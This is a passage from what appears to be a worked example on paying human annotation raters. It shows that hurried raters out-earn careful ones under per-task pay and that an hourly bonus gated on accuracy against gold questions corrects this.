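| Hourly earnings, paid $2 per task | $24.50 | $46.00 |
| Hourly earnings, paid $20 an hour | $24.50 | $26.00 |

The hurried rater collects more bonuses per hour despite being less accurate, so raising the bonus increases that advantage. Even with hourly pay, the hurried rater earns slightly more. The requester can correct this by paying an hourly bonus to raters whose accuracy on the gold questions stays above a set standard. The 11,000 items take 1,100 hours, so a $5 hourly bonus that raters earn on 80% of those hours also costs $4,400. If the careful rater meets the standard and the hurried one doesn't, the careful rater earns $25 an hour and the hurried one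 $20.
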